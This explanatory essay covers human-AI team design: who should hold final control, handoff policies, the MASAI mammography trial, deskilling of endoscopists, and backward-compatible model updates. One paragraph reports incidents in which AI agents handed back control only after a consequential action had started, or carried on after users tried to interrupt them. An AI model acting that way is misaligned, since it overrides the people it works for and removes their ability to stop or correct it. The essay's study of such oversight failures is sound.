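Sellen and Horvitz, in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, argue that the human should keep final control, as the captain of an aircraft does. Their main reason is responsibility, since people usually take the blame when an automated system fails, even if it was poorly designed. A clear hierarchy establishes who must check the sources of information and consider what a recommended action would mean in circumstances the system was not built for.

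They concede that human oversight does not always improve the result, since machines are more accurate on some predictive and diagnostic tasks. Their case therefore depends more on who has to answer for the decision than on who is right more often. They also suggest that designers consider when machines should monitor people, as a spelling checker does, instead of the reverse.

Giving the final decision to a person who is wrong can also cause deaths. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of air-safety slides, attributes some fatal accidents to human distrust and gives the long delay in adopting Auto-GCAS as an example. Work on the system began in 1984, and the Air Force scheduled its first operational use for 2014. But distrust does not explain all of those 30 years. According to the history by Niedober and colleagues, the first version covered only some flight conditions, the Air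 Force ran short of money for the work in 1996, and the test that established the 1.5-second rule took place in 1997.

A flight-simulator study also favours letting the system act. In *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024), a non-pilot operator worked with an automated pilot on a surveillance mission at sea. The aircraft suffered less damage when the automated pilot avoided enemy ships by itself than when the operator had to intervene. This result supports automatic avoidance of a known danger, but it is weak evidence for overriding an expert who has a reason to continue.

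The co-pilot comparison allows for a system that challenges the person. Sellen and Horvitz cite the Tenerife disaster of 1977, in which the junior crew's reluctance to question the captain played a part. They also expect a co-pilot to act as a backup and take over tasks when necessary. That would include taking control from an unconscious captain to prevent a crash, despite the chain of command.

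Much of the disagreement disappears if the person can decide in advance when the system may override them. Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so a pilot who leaves it on has accepted that it will take control in one narrow situation. Niedober and colleagues report that 65% of test pilots who knew the system well, when asked how much automation they would accept in it, chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Other pilots might answer differently.

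Accounts differ on what a pilot can do once a recovery has begun. NASA describes the system as locking the pilot's controls until the aircraft is clear, while Lockheed Martin mentions an override function, and the student who woke up was able to add to the pull. A designer should specify what the pilot can do, because if the map is wrong, a conscious pilot may be the only one who can see the error.

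Advance permission gives a person little control if they don't know what the system may do, as with MCAS, or cannot stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which software agents returned control only after a consequential action had begun or finished, and others in which an agent carried on after the user had tried to interrupt it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that people be able to intervene without constantly monitoring the system, and that the system be able to resume afterwards instead of shutting down entirely.

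### Errors and preferences

All of these methods need a standard for what counts as an error. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the agent's own values. Suppose the agent values overtaking a slow truck at 8 points and staying behind it at 5. If the driver stays behind, the method labels this as a blind spot when the margin is 2, because the gap of 3 points exceeds it. But if the driver dislikes overtaking and a calm journey is worth 4 extra points to her, staying behind is worth 9 and is the right choice.

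More data of the same kind would not show whether the driver has a blind spot or a preference, because both are systematic differences between what the person does and what the agent would do. The driver will stay behind the next hundred trucks in either case, and the system will only become more certain of the label it has already assigned.

The system can help distinguish an error from a preference by giving the person information she may have missed. If the driver moves over after being told that the next lane is clear, this suggests that she had made an error. If she stays behind the truck, she probably prefers to. In the hospital, the software could point out that a dose is a tenth of the usual amount and ask whether the doctor intends it. She may find a misplaced decimal point, or she may explain that the patient reacted badly to the full dose. Her answer is not conclusive, because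 people who are mistaken can also insist that they are right, but it gives the system evidence that it could not get by watching.

When there is no time to ask, the system has to rely on goals that it can safely assume the person shares. Almost every pilot wants to avoid the ground, but drivers differ widely over how fast to travel or when to overtake. Automatic action is therefore easier to justify when it prevents a collision than when it corrects an inefficient route. A preference also carries less weight when other people bear the risk. A driver may choose a slow journey, but even if she likes to follow closely, the system may still intervene to keep her from hitting the car in front.

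## Testing the team and keeping the person able to take over

A team may perform worse than expected because the person and the system fail in the same situations, or because control passes between them at the wrong moments. A test has to distinguish these problems, because fixing the first takes a different system or better information, while fixing the second takes a different policy for passing control. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled measured the person alone, the system alone and one version of the team, which shows whether the team succeeded but not why.

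### The same cases under different arrangements

Suppose a company runs self-driving delivery vehicles that a remote operator can take over. It picks 1,000 difficult situations from past journeys and replays each one in a simulator from the same starting point. The results below are invented. In all three team arrangements, the operator drives in 300 of the situations.

| Arrangement | Situations handled safely |
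|---|---|
| Operator alone | 900 |
| Vehicle alone | 920 |
| Team with fixed turns, in an order the operator knows | 908 |
| Team with random turns | 902 |
| Team with the designed policy, which chooses the operator's turns | 946 |
| Best possible assignment | 980 |

The designer calculates the result of the last arrangement from the first two instead of running it, as for the skin clinic. The calculation adds the situations that both parties handled when each worked alone (840), those that only the operator handled (60) and those that only the vehicle handled (80).

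Each comparison answers a different question:

- **Best assignment and vehicle alone (60 more).** This is the complementarity available.
- **Designed policy and random turns (44 more).** The operator drives equally often in both, so the difference comes from choosing the turns well.
- **Designed policy and vehicle alone (26 more).** The vehicle is the better party alone, so this is complementary team performance. A company that reported only the 44 would make its policy look better than it is.
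- **Random turns and a simple average (12 fewer).** If changing hands cost nothing, random turns should score 0.3 × 900 + 0.7 × 920 = 914. The team scored 902, perhaps because operators had not yet understood the situation when they took over.
- **Fixed and random turns (6 more).** This is the value of knowing when one's turn will come.

The designed policy still scores 34 below the best assignment, and the designer can find out why. The simulator's log records who had control in each situation, and the solo runs show how well that party did there alone. Suppose the policy's choices would have scored 958 if each party had performed as it did in its solo runs. Then 22 of the 34 were lost by choosing the wrong party and 12 in the changes of control.

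The ceiling of 980 is an estimate, and it can be too high or too low. It can be too high because it includes successes that were luck. If two parties each have an independent 50% chance of handling a case, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, but no policy could predict which one. Repeating some of the situations shows how much of the ceiling comes from this kind of luck. The ceiling can be too low because it leaves out situations that the two could handle only together.

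Operators remember situations, so each should see a given situation only once. The company should also assign operators to arrangements at random and test enough situations to distinguish real differences from chance. With 1,000 situations, chance is very unlikely to produce the difference of 44, but it could easily produce the difference of 6 between fixed and random turns.

### Counting the errors of coordination

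The missing 34 situations become more useful to the designer when sorted by what went wrong.

| Error | How to recognise it | Number | Situations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed handoff | The vehicle kept control and failed, but the operator alone would have coped | 14 | 14 |
| Needless handoff | The vehicle handed over a situation it could have handled | 248 | 8 |
| Late handoff | The operator could have coped but had too little time | 7 | 7 |
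| Failed handback | Neither party had control, or the vehicle resumed where it could not cope | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful intervention | One party stepped in and spoiled what the other was handling | 2 | 2 |

Most needless handoffs did no visible harm because the operator also handled the situation. But if each of those 240 handoffs took half a minute, together they took up two hours of the operator's attention, and an operator who gets many needless handoffs may respond more slowly to the necessary ones. A designer who looked only at the safety score would miss these problems.

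The counts also need weights, because one late handoff at a crossing may do more harm than a hundred needless ones. The designer should judge lateness by how much time the person needed, whereas the CowCorpus timing score uses the moment the person stepped in.

### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

Hospitals can't repeat a patient's care under six arrangements, so they have to assign different patients to each and compare the groups. Researchers in Sweden did this in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

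In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University describes, but it never cleared a woman by itself.

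Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading. The analysis covered 53,043 women in the first group and 52,872 in the second (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one.

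| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, which also reports a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an early analysis of the first 80,033 women found detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

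The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (about 82 cancers, against 93 without it), but the trial does not establish that AI reduced the rate. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, as the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

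The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because much of it came from extra detections at screening. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, 76 more, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of those extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel considers overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

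MASAI gives strong evidence that one arrangement can match two radiologists with far less reading. Because no group had the software decide alone, the trial cannot show complementary team performance. It also does not separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. To test the scores, a trial could show the marks in both groups and choose second readings by score in one and at random in the other. A 44% reduction would cut the readings per 100 examinations from 200 to 112, so the random group would need about 12 second readings per 100 examinations.

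The trial also doesn't establish when the marks should appear during a reading. Marks that appear at once may draw the radiologist's eye away from the rest of the image. If they appear only after she has recorded an opinion, she has to look twice. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score could send an examination to a joint discussion that neither had requested (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The two trials differ in too many ways for a comparison to settle the best timing, which would take a trial that randomised when the marks appear. Designers could still learn little from such a trial about handing over a moving vehicle, because mammograms can wait for a reader.

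### Bainbridge's ironies

A team that passes its test at launch can get worse without any change to the system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control and flight decks. She observed that designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate. People are then left mostly to watch the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

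Skills decline without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated system may have lost the skill to run the process by hand. Yet taking over is likely to require more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong. The operator also has to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

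Bainbridge's argument about watching drew on wartime research by Norman Mackworth, who asked people to follow a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. In a two-hour session, they missed more double steps after the first half hour. She concluded from such studies that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens.

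Failures are harder to watch for when a system is reliable, because they are rarer. If a system makes one serious error in 10,000 cases, a person who checks 50 cases a day will see one about every 200 working days.

Experiments in medicine suggest something similar, although watching a pointer is much duller than examining a patient, and a doctor who uses AI still does her own searching. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI marked growths in the bowel, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both are early experiments, and neither shows how months of use affect a doctor's skill.

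### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a change in ordinary practice. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with examinations from the three months after, on days when the AI was off. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience,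 and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It also remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it.

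The comparison has several weaknesses, though, and the researchers discuss most of them:

- The patients differed. The later group included more men and had different reasons for the examination, and the reason was unknown for 37% of patients overall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doubts that the adjustment removed all such differences, and finds it unclear whether the researchers had randomised every patient in the later group.
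- The centres became busier. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed places for patients on the waiting list. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel.
- The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as it would if those centres had simply had an unusually good few months before.
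- Advanced adenomas, which matter most, were as common as before, at about 0.06 per examination.

The rate with AI on was also below the earlier 28.4%, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Both later rates would fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or if the doctors had lost some skill and the AI made up for part of the loss. The study cannot distinguish these explanations.

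If the loss of skill is real, it also distorts tests of the team. In a comparison of only the later months, AI would appear to raise adenoma detection from 22.4% to 25.3% of patients, but the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had AI. A designer should therefore measure the person alone before the system is introduced, not only on days when it is off.

Two other studies found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

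| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards. The second result is less reassuring than it appears, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends down to a rate of roughly 23%, which would be a fall almost as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might disappear once doctors stop using AI.

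*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size, which might mean that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged 20 millimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in ways the study had not measured. These data cannot settle the question because the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random.

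Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore a plausible risk, but the evidence is mixed. Three of the Polish study's researchers described the study as generating a hypothesis rather than proving one. They were replying to letters about it, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

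### When a more accurate update makes the team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested the danger the skin clinic faced, that an update would move the system's errors to cases people had learned not to check. Online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective, and an AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average, and workers had to learn when Marvin failed to make money.

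Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, some workers got an updated version that was right 85% of the time. One group got a compatible update, whose errors all fell within the old pattern, for example only on small blue squares. Another got an incompatible update, whose errors included new kinds of object. The compatible update raised the team's score, but the incompatible one lowered it below the score of workers who had received no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

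An extreme example with the same payments shows how large the loss can be. Suppose 20 objects in 100 are blue squares and Marvin is wrong about all of them. A worker who has learned this accepts the other 80 answers.

| | Marvin's errors | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20 blue squares | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, old habits | 15 small blue squares | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update, old habits | 15 red circles | $0.20 |
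| Either update, once the worker has learned the new pattern | 15 | $3.40 |

With the incompatible update, the worker accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, which earns $2.60 and loses $2.40. If the worker took 100 objects to notice the change, then at a gain of 20 cents per 100 objects, the worker would need another 1,500 to recover the $3.00 lost.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a *compatibility score*:

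compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

The incompatible update has a compatibility score of 65/80, or 0.81, and the compatible one scores 1. To test ordinary retraining, the researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000. One that predicted deaths in hospital improved from 0.68 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its compatibility score was 0.40. A doctor who had learned when to trust the old version would have had to relearn this for the new one.

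Their remedy is to make new errors more expensive during training:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

If λ is 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts double. In tests on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. The game showed that compatible updates help people, and the data tests showed that retraining can produce more compatible updates, but Bansal and colleagues did not give the retrained classifiers to people who had used the old ones. The workers in the game also had no expertise of their own, and a doctor who can judge a case herself might notice a new kind of error sooner.

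Different people rely on a system for different cases, so one update can suit some and not others. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the training to each user. In one data set, where family categories such as "wife" and "own child" stood in for users, one version of the method improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 71.9% for one category and worsened it by 20.7% for another. Personalized updates also give a hospital many versions to test. The hospital may do better to make one reasonably compatible update and show staff examples of what has changed.

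Updates matter for MASAI's arrangement too, because they change which mammograms get a second reader. In a retrospective study of Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so more of these cancers would get two readers. But the totals don't show how many cancers dropped below the top score, and a hospital should examine those cancers before it installs the update.

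### Practice and planned turns

Practice without the system is a sensible remedy for fading skill, but nobody has shown that it works for AI in medicine. Yuichi Mori, who took part in both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov propose something similar for trainees in a letter published alongside theirs.

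The Polish results give a reason to doubt that unaided work is enough to preserve skill. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies in the study without it. If their skill declined, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may need feedback to preserve skill, and ordinary work seldom provides it, because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Practicing on recorded examinations with known answers would provide that feedback.

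Practising on recordings also avoids the risk of missing adenomas in patients while the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain held in ordinary practice, 100 colonoscopies without AI would leave about 8 more patients with undetected adenomas. Turning the AI off might make no difference to patients of experienced doctors like those in Norway, who did no better with it.

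Planned human turns, in which the person regularly does part of the real work that the system could have done, help maintain attention as well as skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested planned turns in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). People in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while watching for failures in the automation that looked after the engine gauges. At first, they noticed few failures. Some then looked after the gauges themselves for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, they noticed significantly more failures than people who had not taken a turn.

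That is direct evidence that a planned turn can restore attention, though it comes from one laboratory task with three half-hour sessions. It doesn't show how often a driver or an operator would need a turn over months, or whether the effect would fade as turns became routine. Planned turns are safest in situations that both parties can handle, such as the 840 in the delivery example. But easy turns don't prepare anyone for the rare emergency, so they can't replace the simulator.

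### Measuring again

Even with these remedies, a designer should repeat the test after every update, after every change in the kind of case, and at regular intervals in between, because people change even when the system and the cases don't. Google's mammography AI had performed well on 115,973 past mammograms, but when researchers installed it at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*).

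Van de Sande and colleagues advise hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. A combined figure can stay level while the system improves and the person's own performance declines, and the hospital would then discover the decline only when the system failed.

Such monitoring needs more cases than one doctor provides. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 examinations in each period. It can pool its doctors' results, or give each doctor the same set of recordings every year. Recordings keep the cases the same from year to year, but the doctors know they are being tested and may look harder than usual. A hospital could avoid that problem by mixing a few recorded cases unannounced into a radiologist's normal list, but it can't do the same with live colonoscopies.
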